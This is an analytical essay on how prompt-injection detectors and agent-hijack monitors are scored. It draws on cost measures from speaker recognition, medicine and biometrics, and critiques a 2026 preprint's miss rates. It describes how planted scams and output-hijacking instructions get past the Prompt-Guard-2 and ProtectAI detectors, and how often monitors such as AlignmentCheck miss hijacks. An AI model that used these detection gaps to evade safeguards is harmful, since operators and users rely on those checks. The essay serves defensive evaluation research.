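Cárdenas and colleagues observed that researchers rarely used measures that include the base rate and costs when they proposed new detectors. They attributed this partly to the measures themselves, which came from unrelated theories and were hard to compare. The other reason was that the likelihood of an attack or the costs may not be known in advance, and both can change while the detector is running. They warned that an evaluation with wrongly estimated values "might not be of much value". They supported the ROC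 curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, for the same reason. It separates how well a detector classifies from the uncertain quantities that determine the cost of its errors.

They also wanted to give the operator more than the curve. On an ROC plot, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line. When correct decisions have zero cost, the line's slope is (1 − p)·C(0,1) / (p·C(1,0)), which is the threshold from the likelihood-ratio rule. An operator who is unsure of the base rate and costs can therefore vary this slope over a plausible range and see whether the best threshold moves much. If the threshold hardly moves, a rough guess at the base rate is good enough.

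Other researchers considered costs subjective and tried to avoid them. Their measure, intrusion detection capability, is the proportion by which a detector's output reduces uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion. Cárdenas and colleagues showed that maximising this measure amounts to minimising an expected cost, with specific costs assigned to missed intrusions and false alarms. In their example, which uses one detector's results from a 1998 test by the US research agency DARPA and a base rate of 6.52 in 100,000, the implied cost is 15.5 for a missed intrusion and 0.22 for a false alarm, a ratio of about 72. Nobody chose that ratio; it follows from the base rate and the detector's error rates. The measure therefore still includes a judgement about costs, but one that is harder to inspect.

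### Net benefit in medicine

Vickers and Elkin proposed a related measure in 2006 for tests and statistical models that help doctors decide whom to treat. They called it net benefit:

Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of patients. The threshold probability, p_t, is the chance of disease at which a doctor or patient would be indifferent between treating and not treating. Someone who would accept 100 unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer has a p_t of 1 in 101, so p_t / (1 − p_t) is 1/100. This ratio corresponds to C_fa / C_miss, and net benefit equals π minus the expected cost divided by C_miss. For a given population and cost ratio, the test with the highest net benefit therefore has the lowest expected cost.

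Vickers and Elkin proposed their form of net benefit because measures of accuracy left out what happened to patients as a result of the test, while a full decision analysis required data on outcomes that researchers often lacked. Net benefit requires only one preference, expressed as p_t. Since patients differ in that preference, Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit over a range of p_t. Their decision curve includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one, so a reader can see whether the test is worth using.

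Net benefit includes the base rate without anyone having to state it, because the counts of true and false positives come from a sample of patients. This works if the sample resembles the patients the doctor will see. Test sets for injection detectors usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic probably does. In Biswas's test set, 60 of the 838 documents (7.2%) are planted scams or misinformation. With the cost ratio of 100, a decision curve drawn from those raw counts would show a higher net benefit for blocking every document than for using the larger Meta model. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the same detector and cost ratio, blocking nothing would have the highest net benefit. A tester who wants to report net benefit on such a set has to replace its share of attacks with an estimate for real traffic.

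### Speaker recognition: the tester sets the prior

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996. The task is to decide whether a particular person, the target, is speaking in a recording. The target plays the part that an attack plays in injection detection, because it is the thing the software has to find. NIST's detection cost function is the expected cost with different names:

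C_Det = C_Miss·P_Target·P_Miss + C_FalseAlarm·(1 − P_Target)·P_FalseAlarm

NIST sets P_Target, the prior probability that a recording contains the target, and the costs of a miss and a false alarm. *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* (Przybocki, Martin and Le, 2006) gives a prior of 0.01, a miss cost of 10 and a false-alarm cost of 1. The paper notes that the prior "need not, and does not" match the share of targets in the test recordings, since it represents an application that might be of interest. NIST can therefore include as many target recordings as it needs to measure the miss rate precisely and still score each system as if targets were rare.

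To make the cost easier to read, NIST divides it by the best cost that a system could achieve without listening to the recordings, by always saying yes or always saying no. When always saying no is the cheaper of these, the result is:

C_Norm = P_Miss + β·P_FalseAlarm, where β = (C_FalseAlarm / C_Miss) × (1 − P_Target) / P_Target

A score of 1 means the system is no better than that default. The 2006 values make β 9.9. The injection example at a base rate of 0.1% happens to give a β of 9.99, so NIST's old function fits it almost exactly. The larger Meta model would score 1.67 and the smaller one 1.17, both worse than flagging nothing.

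The parameters have changed a good deal since then. For its 2020 challenge on telephone speech, NIST used a prior of 0.05 with equal costs, which makes β 19. For the 2024 evaluation, NIST (2024) again made the costs equal but averaged the normalised costs at two priors, 0.01 and 0.005, which make β 99 and 199. A false alarm therefore counts for at least ten times as much relative to a miss as it did in 2006. A system that accepts many misses to keep false alarms low could rank higher because of that change alone. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 evaluation as the latest in the series.

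β is also the likelihood ratio at which the cost-minimising rule says to accept a recording as the target. Systems in the 2024 evaluation had to submit the logarithm of a likelihood ratio for each trial, and NIST applied the threshold log β itself. If a system's ratios are too high or too low, its decisions at that threshold will be poor and its cost will rise. NIST also calculates the minimum cost, which uses the threshold that would have worked best in hindsight. The gap between the two shows how much a system lost through badly scaled scores rather than through an inability to tell speakers apart.

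The evaluation also fixes how much each kind of trial counts. For the audio track, NIST splits the trials into eight groups by the speaker's gender, by whether the recordings come from the same kind of source, and by whether the languages match. It computes the cost for each group and takes a plain average, so a system's score does not improve just because the test set has many trials in an easy group. An injection benchmark could average over attack types in the same way. Equal weights would still be a choice about the attack mix, but an explicit one.

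Some evaluations leave the prior out of their main measure. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker verification challenge, ranks systems by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Its second measure is a NIST-style minimum cost, with a prior of 0.01 and equal costs. The equal error rate is simple and requires no assumptions about the application. But Przybocki and colleagues explained that NIST preferred to focus on thresholds where false alarms are much rarer than misses, and that using the equal error rate assumes that someone has already set the threshold perfectly.

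### A prior for spoofed speech

The ASVspoof challenges test detectors of spoofed speech, such as a synthetic voice or a replayed recording that an attacker uses to impersonate someone. The organisers ranked entries in the first two challenges, in 2015 and 2017, by equal error rate. For 2019 they adopted the tandem detection cost function. It scores the spoofing detector together with the speaker verifier behind it, because a spoof that gets past the detector does no harm if the verifier rejects it. Similarly, an injection that gets past a detector does no harm if the language model does not follow it.

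The function needs three priors, because a voice can belong to the genuine user, an ordinary impostor or a spoofing attacker. The organisers assumed that 94.05% of attempts are genuine, 0.95% come from ordinary impostors and 5% are spoofs. They set the cost of wrongly accepting anybody at 10 and the cost of turning away a genuine user at 1. With those values, the function before normalisation is:

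Cost = 0.9405·P(genuine user rejected) + 0.095·P(impostor accepted) + 0.5·P(spoof accepted)

An increase of one percentage point in the share of spoofs accepted therefore adds about half as much to the measure as the same increase in the share of users rejected. If spoofs made up 0.5% of attempts, the fraction would be about a twentieth. The 5% is the organisers' assumption, not an estimate of how often criminals attack voice systems. The 2024 challenge, ASVspoof 5, kept the 5% assumption but used other cost functions for its main rankings, including one that does not require the detector and the verifier to be separate.

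### Leaving the prior to the user

A detection cost function describes one application, or two in NIST's current version. Brümmer and du Preez (2006) wanted to evaluate detectors that could serve any application, which they called application-independent. Such a detector reports a likelihood ratio and leaves the decision to the user. They proposed a measure called Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

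Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/L) over targets + average of log₂(1 + L) over non-targets]

A detector that always reports a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1. The penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. A target with a ratio of 0.003 contributes 8.4 to the first average, and one with a ratio of 0.0001 contributes 13.3. Biswas's severity measure hardly distinguishes scores of 0.003 and 0.0001, because it assigns them severities of 0.997 and 0.9999.

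Brümmer and du Preez derived Cllr from the cost functions and interpreted it as an expected cost over a range of applications, each with its own prior and costs. They also showed how to split it into two parts, one measuring how well the detector separates the classes and the other measuring the loss from badly scaled likelihood ratios. The evaluator does not have to supply a prior, and the number of targets in the test set does not affect the weights, because the formula averages targets and non-targets separately.

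Cllr is still an average, so it weights some applications more than others. A detector can have a good average but do badly at the extreme thresholds that suit very rare attacks, and an operator of an injection detector is likely to need those thresholds. Przybocki and colleagues reported that NIST planned to try graphs showing the range of applications over which a system's ratios were reliable. Such a graph would be more useful than the average to somebody with a particular base rate in mind.

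In *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) complained that researchers and vendors typically sidestep the question in the title and publish conditional error rates instead. In their answer, the vendor supplies likelihood ratios and the user supplies the prior, and together these give the error rate of a user who follows the cost-minimising rule. If the ratios are perfectly scaled and both errors cost the same, that error rate is at most the smallest of the equal error rate, the prior P, and 1 − P. The user can always get an error rate of P or 1 − P by giving the same answer every time.

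The bound is useful for checking claims about rare events. If 0.1% of inputs are attacks, a detector that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.1%. An equal error rate of 5%, which sounds fairly good, is therefore almost no help in predicting how many errors the user will see. Brümmer and colleagues also extend the method to unequal costs, an extension that an operator guarding against injections would need.

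### A standard that reports each attack type separately

A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor, for instance with a silicone fingerprint or a mask. The international standard for testing defences against it is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). This second edition replaced one from 2017, and ISO/IEC still list it as current. It defines two main error rates for the detector:

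- APCER = attacks of one type that the detector accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type
- BPCER = genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

The standard's measures are a miss rate for each type of attack and a false-positive rate, neither of which includes a base rate or a cost. The standard leaves the trade-off between security and convenience to whoever decides to use the product, and it excludes the security of the overall system from its scope.

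ISO/IEC's reasons concern the attack mix more than the base rate. In ordinary biometric testing, a large enough group of volunteers can represent the future users, but no set of fake fingers can represent all future fakes. Material, age, thickness, moisture and method of manufacture all affect the detector, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of types. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not carry over to a new material. An error rate above zero proves only that a type of attack can succeed, and another laboratory might get a higher or lower rate because the result also depends on the tester's skill.

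The standard uses two imaginary systems and ten types of attack to illustrate the danger of pooling. System 1 detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 detects 85% of every type. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth type can defeat it every time. If something prevents attackers from using that type, System 1 is the better choice. System 1 misses more attacks than System 2 once the tenth type makes up more than 15% of them. Past attacks would be a poor guide to that share, because attackers will switch to whichever type works.

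For this reason, the standard also defines an APCER for a given level of attacker skill and resources, which is the rate for the most successful type of attack within that level. Using the worst case removes the need to guess the mix of attack types. Cárdenas and colleagues similarly looked for the intrusion detector that performs best against the worst type of attack rather than on average. A worst-case miss rate can greatly overstate the risk to an application that few skilled attackers care about, and it doesn't help decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

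The 2023 edition also added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of impostor attacks that the full system accepts plus the share of genuine users that it rejects, at a fixed threshold. The sum has no explicit prior, but anyone who uses it to choose between products is in effect minimising NIST's normalised cost with β set to 1. If 1 attempt in 1,000 were an attack, one successful attack would count the same as 999 rejected users.

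## A 2026 test panel that excludes deployed risk

The miss rates in the running example come from a June 2026 preprint by Biswas. Like ISO/IEC's biometric standard, his evaluation gives separate error rates for different types of attack and includes no base rate. He also explicitly excludes deployed risk. The preprint is therefore a good test of what an operator can learn from such an evaluation.

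His question was what happens when developers choose a threshold on a clean benchmark and then leave it alone while the attacks change.

### Detectors, tests and thresholds

Biswas tested three detectors on five sets of inputs. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and the two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, all run as their makers released them.

| Test | Attacks | Benign inputs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
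| Direct prompts | 263 | 399 | stand-alone injections and ordinary prompts |
| Planted scams | 60 | 778 | scams and misinformation inserted in emails and tables |
| Planted hijacks | 150 | 778 | instructions to encode, encipher, reverse or translate the output, or to use emoji |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 398 | stand-alone role-play and jailbreak prompts |
| Trigger words | 0 | 339 | harmless prompts with words typical of injections |

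The planted attacks come from BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Biswas added one instruction to the end of each document. Both planted tests use the same 778 benign documents. He dropped BIPIA's harmless instructions, such as a request to recommend a book, because a detector that does not flag them is arguably right.

Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on the 399 benign direct prompts, so that it flags about four of them. The thresholds were 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Meta model and 0.021 for the smaller one. He used them unchanged in all five tests. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) had complained in *Gate AI* that thresholds in published evaluations are often tuned separately for each dataset or not disclosed, and Biswas adopted their remedy of one fixed operating point.

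The threshold depends on only about the top four of 399 scores, so a different set of prompts might have produced a different threshold. The preprint's confidence intervals omit this uncertainty because Biswas computed them by resampling only the attacks.

### What the detectors missed

The next table gives each detector's miss rate, with its false-positive rate in brackets. The last column shows results for a detector Biswas added for comparison. He asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

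| Test | ProtectAI-v2 | Meta, 86M | Meta, 22M | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 0.548 (0.010) | 0.532 (0.010) | 0.837 (0.010) | 0.312 (0.010) |
| Planted scams | 0.650 (0.397) | 0.217 (0.145) | 0.900 (0.027) | 0.467 (0.001) |
| Planted hijacks | 0.693 (0.397) | 0.693 (0.145) | 0.967 (0.027) | 0.805 (0.001) |
| Jailbreaks | 0.136 (0.013) | 0.010 (0.166) | 0.083 (0.196) | 0.081 (0.088) |
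| Trigger words | none (0.460) | none (0.192) | none (0.130) | none (0.029) |

Across the three released detectors, the miss rate ranges from 1% to 97%. Biswas chose the thresholds on the direct prompts to give a 1% false-positive rate. Even on that set, with no distribution shift, all three detectors miss more than half of the attacks. The false-positive rate stays at 1% only on that set, and it reaches 46% for ProtectAI-v2 on harmless prompts with trigger words.

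Resetting the threshold doesn't make the released detectors reliable on planted attacks. When Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 98.3% of the scams and 99.3% of the hijacks. The larger Meta model missed 68.3% of the scams, and the smaller one missed every hijack. The judge, by contrast, ranks a random hijack above a random benign document 91% of the time, but its frozen threshold is too high for documents, where it flags only one benign document in a thousand. An operator could lower the threshold to catch more hijacks with a tolerable increase in false alarms.

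*When Benchmarks Lie*, an analysis of 18 datasets, supports the finding about indirect attacks. It found that Prompt-Guard-2, LlamaGuard (another classifier) and language models used as judges detected between 7% and 37% of indirect attacks on agents. It also found that testing a classifier on held-out data from its training sources inflates the area under the ROC curve by 8.4 percentage points, which is a good reason to test on unfamiliar sources, as Biswas tried to do.

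Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists the panel's jailbreak dataset among the detector's training data, so the miss rate of 0.136 may well be lower than it would be on jailbreaks the detector was not trained on. Yet the card also warns that the detector does not detect jailbreaks.

Part of the hijack test covers attacks that Meta had stopped trying to detect. Meta built Prompt-Guard-2 to find explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt-Guard also had a separate label for text that might make a model follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped the label because the objective was too broad to be useful. A planted request to translate the output may never mention earlier instructions, so it can fall outside what Prompt-Guard-2 was built to find. Missing such a request matters just as much to an operator who needs that protection,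 but it is weaker evidence that Meta built the detector badly.

Other published figures for the same products look much better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the two Meta models catch 46.8% and 16.3% of Biswas's direct injections, compared with 97.5% and 88.7% of the attacks in Meta's own jailbreak benchmark. *Prompt Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's software documentation, reports a 3% false-positive rate for a Prompt-Guard-2 model on the trigger-word prompts, compared with 19% and 13% in the panel. The page uses the detector's native threshold, while Biswas uses very low thresholds. An operator who installs the software with its default settings will therefore see error rates that the panel does not report.

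Biswas also tested why the detectors miss planted instructions. He scored the same instructions alone and inside documents, in harmful and harmless wordings. Planting an instruction in a document is what makes it an indirect injection, so a detector that recognised this structure should give it a higher score. ProtectAI-v2's average score for harmlessly worded instructions instead fell from 0.523 to 0.070. Length does not explain the drop, because the instructions scored 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding but 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around them. The larger Meta model scored the harmlessly worded instructions at 0.005 or less both alone and inside documents. Biswas labels the experiment exploratory, but it suggests that a miss rate depends on the choice of host documents as well as the choice of attacks.

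### Confidence on missed attacks

The main measure in the preprint is severity, S, the mean of 1 − p over missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. Biswas adds two measures that cover every attack, caught or missed:

- Attack-conditional calibration error = Σ_b (attacks in bin b ÷ all attacks) × |1 − mean p in bin b|
- Attack-class Brier score = mean of (1 − p)² over all attacks

A calibration error compares scores with outcomes after sorting the scores into ranges, or bins. When every input is an attack, the right answer is always 1, so no score can be too high. The bins then make no difference, and the error is one minus the average score. The Brier score squares the gap between each score and 1 before averaging, which gives more weight to scores near zero.

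Biswas reports severity for the released detectors in eleven cases, and it is between 0.990 and 0.999 in all of them. He withholds it for the larger Meta model on jailbreaks, where that model missed only four attacks. The judge's severity is 1.000 on every test. The attack-conditional error varies far more, from 0.059 on jailbreaks to 0.997 on hijacks, both for the larger Meta model.

Before running the panel, Biswas had fixed its main comparison, which was whether severity stays near its maximum while the miss rate varies. It could hardly have failed, because severity's floor of one minus the threshold was 0.972 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.996 for the larger Meta model and 0.979 for the smaller one. On average the misses do score well below the thresholds, but the caught attacks can score almost as low. Since every attack is either missed or caught:

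Attack-conditional error = FNR × S + (1 − FNR) × (mean of 1 − p over caught attacks)

For the larger Meta model on hijacks, the reported values give 0.997 = 0.693 × 0.998 + 0.307 × 0.995. The 30.7% of hijacks it catches score about 0.005 on average, and the 69.3% it misses score about 0.002. An application that read either score as a probability would treat the document as safe. The detector flags the higher-scoring group only because its threshold is 0.004.

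Severity can also improve while a detector gets worse. Suppose two attacks score 0.001 and two score 0.4. At a threshold of 0.1, the detector misses two of the four, and S is 0.999. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses all four, but S drops to about 0.80 because the two additional misses have higher scores. Severity also depends on the scale of the scores. If a vendor replaced every score and the threshold with their square roots, the detector would flag the same documents, but the severity of a miss scored at 0.002 would fall from 0.998 to 0.955.

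Biswas describes earlier versions of the indirect test that he discarded as invalid. In one, he scored the injected instructions without any document around them. In another, he counted BIPIA's harmless requests as attacks. Severity was near 0.99 in both. Because severity is nearly the same for the sound test and these two unsound ones, it carries little information at these thresholds. The attack-conditional error has no such floor and is more useful.

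He concludes from the high severity that sending uncertain cases to a person won't help, because the misses don't look uncertain. This is true if reviewers pick out scores near 0.5, but they could instead take the highest-scoring documents among those that passed, however small the scores are. The success of that approach depends on whether attacks tend to score above benign documents. For the judge they usually do, even though its severity is at the maximum.

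### The synthetic base-rate sweep

Biswas uses a simulation to illustrate that severity and the other attack-conditional measures don't depend on the base rate. He fixed a synthetic set of scores and a threshold, then varied the share of benign inputs over several orders of magnitude. The attack-conditional measures stayed flat, while pooled calibration error changed.

The flat lines follow from the definitions. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) prove more generally that a measure built from the class shares and the mean squared error within each class is unaffected by class balance if and only if it depends on the within-class errors alone. The attack-class Brier score is one of those errors. The other is the mean squared score on benign inputs, which the panel doesn't report.

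The sweep used no real detector and kept the simulated attacks the same at every base rate. It therefore confirms that the formulas work as intended, but it cannot show whether a deployed detector's miss rate stays the same when attacks become more common, because that depends on the attackers and the traffic.

### How pooled calibration error hides missed attacks

Researchers usually measure calibration over all inputs together. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), for example, used the pooled error to show that under jailbreak attacks guard models are generally worse calibrated when they classify prompts than when they classify responses. Biswas objects that a low pooled error can conceal confident misses. With N inputs sorted into bins, the measure is:

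Pooled calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

His proposition is that if m missed attacks each score at most some small value e, their severity is at least 1 − e, but together they add at most m / N to the pooled error.

Severity is at least 1 − e because each miss contributes at least that much to the average. One missed attack in a bin with n_b inputs raises the share of attacks in that bin by at most 1 / n_b. The bin has weight n_b / N in the total, so one missed attack can change the total by at most 1 / N, and m missed attacks can change it by at most m / N. If benign inputs accumulate while m stays fixed, m / N shrinks towards zero and severity does not change.

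From this Biswas concludes that the pooled error can come arbitrarily close to zero while the misses remain as confident as possible. This is true only if the detector gives benign inputs low scores, a condition that the proposition doesn't state, although he mentions it in passing in the proof. As attacks become rare, the pooled error approaches the average score on benign inputs. If that average is 0.2, the pooled error will settle near 0.2.

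Attacks can add at most their share of the test inputs multiplied by the attack-conditional error to the pooled error. Planted scams make up 60 of the panel's 838 inputs, or 7.2%, and the larger Meta model's attack-conditional error on them is 0.907. They can therefore add at most 0.065 to the model's pooled error, which Biswas reports as 0.062.

| Detector and test | Share of attacks | Attack-conditional error | Product | Reported pooled error |
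|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 86M, scams | 0.072 | 0.907 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| Meta 86M, hijacks | 0.162 | 0.997 | 0.161 | 0.159 |
| Meta 22M, scams | 0.072 | 0.982 | 0.070 | 0.066 |
| Meta 22M, hijacks | 0.162 | 0.995 | 0.161 | 0.159 |
| ProtectAI-v2, scams | 0.072 | 0.759 | 0.054 | 0.188 |
| ProtectAI-v2, hijacks | 0.162 | 0.850 | 0.137 | 0.239 |

For the Meta models, the product almost entirely determines the pooled error. The pooled error is slightly smaller than the product because, within a bin, benign inputs that score too high partly cancel attacks that score too low. The larger model's pooled error is about two and a half times as high on hijacks as on scams, mostly because Biswas mixed 150 hijacks but only 60 scams into the same documents.

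ProtectAI-v2 is an exception to this pattern. Its pooled error is well above the product, which implies that it gives benign documents an average score of at least 0.14. Its pooled error would therefore not approach zero even if attacks became very rare.

Biswas says that an error of 0.062 would pass a standard calibration audit. A detector that scored every document at zero would do almost as well, with a pooled error of 0.072. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, its error would fall to 0.001, but it would still catch no attacks. Approving a detector on pooled calibration alone is therefore risky.

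His main example, the larger Meta model on planted scams, supports his argument less clearly than he suggests. It missed only 13 of the 60 attacks, and by his own proposition those misses can add at most 13 / 838, or 0.016, to the pooled error. Most of the model's pooled error of 0.065 comes from the 47 attacks it caught, which it gave an average score of about 0.12. The smaller Meta model fits his argument better, since it missed 54 of the 60 attacks and still had a pooled error of 0.066.

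### The case for leaving deployed risk out

Biswas excludes deployed risk because it is "prevalence-dependent on purpose and is not the subject of the panel." He wants to describe only the detector, and deployed risk also depends on an operator's traffic. He is defining the panel's scope, and doesn't argue that base rates are unknown or that operators should do the multiplication themselves, although both points support his choice.

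The share of attacks in a test set, π, is not a usable base rate. The larger Meta model missed 140 of the 662 direct inputs, or 21%, and 13 of the 838 inputs in the scam test, or 1.6%. Each percentage is π × FNR for its test set. Much of the difference between them comes from how many benign inputs each set happened to include, so neither percentage predicts anything about an operator's traffic.

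Published precision can mislead buyers because it depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Protect AI reports that its detector had a recall of 99.74%, a precision of 91.59% and an accuracy of 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training. These figures imply that about half of the prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged about 9% of the benign ones. At a base rate of 1 attack in 1,000 prompts, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1%, so a buyer who expected 91.59% of alarms to be real attacks would overestimate that share by a factor of nearly ninety.

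An evaluator could avoid that problem by stating an assumed attack rate, as NIST does in its speaker recognition evaluations and as some tests of injection detectors do. The result is then useful to readers whose traffic has a similar attack rate. But attack rates differ between applications and can change within weeks when a new technique spreads. If the miss rate is reported separately, each operator can combine it with their own current attack rate. They can't do this if the evaluator publishes only the product of the two rates without stating the attack rate.

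Leaving π out also keeps detectors comparable, because a shared base rate cannot change which of two detectors has the lower deployed risk on one type of attack. The frozen thresholds make them somewhat less comparable. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Meta model tie on missed hijacks, but ProtectAI-v2 raises far more false alarms and would be more of a burden to run. Meta compared products in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, at settings that each reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Its smaller model prevented 78.4% of attacks there, and Protect AI's detector prevented 22.2%. In Biswas's panel, the smaller Meta model has the higher miss rate of the two on both kinds of planted attack. The two tests also used different attacks, but comparing detectors at the same loss of usefulness is usually fairer for a buyer.

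Some readers will mistake the miss rate of 0.693 for a risk and conclude that most documents are dangerous. If the preprint published deployed risk instead, readers could make the opposite mistake, because 0.0007 sounds negligible even when it means 69 missed attacks a day. The preprint would be better with a few lines converting the miss rate to deployed risk at two or three base rates, which would address both mistakes.

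### Gaming a measure that looks only at attacks

A vendor can reach a miss rate of zero by flagging every input. The same strategy works on the attack-class Brier score, which Biswas calls a proper scoring rule restricted to attacks. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and restricting it to attacks removes this property. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016), a study of classifiers for unbalanced data, advises caution with the Brier score for the rarer class because it falls to zero if every score is 1.

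Weather and economic forecasting have the same problem. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecaster who made the best use of the available information and an alarmist who always predicted 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the alarmist's was 6.96. On only the highest 5% of outcomes, the alarmist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. If evaluators check forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy.

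Biswas has a good defence because he prints the false-positive rate next to every miss rate and says openly that ProtectAI-v2 does badly on it. A vendor who flagged everything would show a false-positive rate of 1. However, his abstract gives miss rates and severities without any false-positive rate, which could mislead someone who reads only the abstract. Reporting the mean squared score on benign inputs next to the attack-class Brier score would also expose a vendor who flagged everything.

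*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends a more thorough remedy from forecasting research, which is to group cases by forecast and average the outcomes in each group, rather than sort cases by outcome. For a detector, this means taking all the documents that scored about 0.01 and counting how many were attacks. That count depends on the base rate, so this method brings back the quantity that Biswas removed. An evaluator without a credible base rate can't usefully apply it, and the practical substitute is a separate error rate for each class.

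### Small attack sets

The 60 planted scams are 30 frauds and 30 pieces of misinformation. The larger Meta model missed 10 of the frauds and 3 of the misinformation texts, while ProtectAI-v2 missed 15 and 24. The two detectors did worse on different halves of the test, and the published miss rates depend on Biswas's equal split as well as on a few individual cases. The larger Meta model's severity of 0.998 on this test is an average over 13 misses.

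Biswas reports intervals for every miss rate. His broad finding that the released detectors miss most planted hijacks doesn't depend on a handful of cases, but the smaller differences do. Leaving out the base rate doesn't avoid this problem, because any uncertainty in the miss rate carries over into the risk. If 100 planted scams arrived each day, his interval for the larger Meta model would mean between 12 and 33 misses.

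All the planted attacks come from one benchmark and appear at the end of the document. Biswas reports a median input length of 19 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or perhaps 15 words, which is surprisingly short for an email or a table with an instruction attached. His length check covers 250 inputs, although the panel has 210 planted attacks. He names a second collection of injected emails as the natural next test, but its attacks are meant to trigger unauthorised tool calls, so he would first have to reconcile the two definitions of an attack.

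### What an operator has to add

To turn the panel's miss rates into deployed risk, an operator needs several figures that Biswas could not supply:

- the share of incoming documents that carry an attack, counted in the same unit as the miss rate
- the mix of attack types, with a miss rate for each
- miss rates at the threshold the operator will use, checked on documents like the operator's own

These give the rate of missed attacks. Calculating the expected loss also requires the share of missed attacks that work on the application's model and the average harm from those that do.

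The panel offers some help in estimating the share of attacks that work. In Biswas's trial on two small language models, attacks that the 86M detector missed worked 44% of the time on the larger model, compared with 37% for those it caught. On the smaller model, the figures were 41% and 45%. He found no sign that the detectors missed mainly weak attacks, although the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate difference. An operator might start with a success rate of two in five for missed attacks too, then replace it with a rate measured on the application's own model.

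Suppose the assistant in the running example receives 50 planted scams and 50 hijacks among its 100,000 daily documents. At the frozen threshold, the larger Meta model would miss about 11 scams and 35 hijacks, a deployed risk of 0.00046. If two in five of the missed attacks worked, about 18 would succeed each day. With 90 scams and 10 hijacks, the base rate would be the same, but the detector would miss about 26 attacks, of which about 11 would succeed. In both cases, the operator would face some 14,500 false alarms a day and would probably raise the threshold to reduce them. The panel's miss rates would then no longer apply.

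## Tests run at stated attack rates

An evaluator can do part of the operator's calculation in advance by stating an attack rate and reporting the resulting precision or number of alerts. Biswas's panel has no such figures, but Abbasi and colleagues report them for detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends and send suspicious sessions to an analyst.

Abbasi and colleagues began by auditing eleven published evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples in the test sets that mixed them with normal sessions. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share. They acknowledge that they did not search systematically and may have missed some detectors.

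### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Their own main test uses AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, with 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. One of their detectors is a logistic regression whose inputs describe which tools the agent called and how it behaved. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.879, so it scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. They set its threshold on training data to flag 80% of attacks. On the test sessions, it flags 77.1% of attacks and 19.2% of harmless sessions.

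The table shows what those two rates mean for 1,000 sessions.

| | Attack share of the test set (50%) | 2% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked sessions | 502 | 20 | 1 |
| True alerts | 387 | 15 | 0.8 |
| False alerts | 96 | 188 | 192 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

In the test set, four out of five alerts are real, but at a 2% attack rate the analyst gets 12.2 false alerts for each true one. A neural network that uses the order of the tool calls does better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238 at the same attack rate, although it detects only 68.2% of attacks. Its precision is three times as high, even though the gap between the two AUROCs looks small.

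Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses an LLM to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. On recorded AgentDojo sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.930 and caught 90.0% of hijacks when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.934 and 88.3% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version flagged 3.8%, so their precisions at a 2% attack rate would be 0.096 and 0.320. The Claude version's precision is uncertain, with an interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because the test had only 392 harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, and its precision at the same attack rate would be only 0.054.

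The choice of harmless sessions also affects precision. In the AgentDrift test, 27% of the harmless sessions are hard negatives, meaning they are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flags these more than three times as often as ordinary sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. With only ordinary sessions, the attack rate would have to fall to about 0.6% to lower precision to 0.039.

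### One test set, any attack rate

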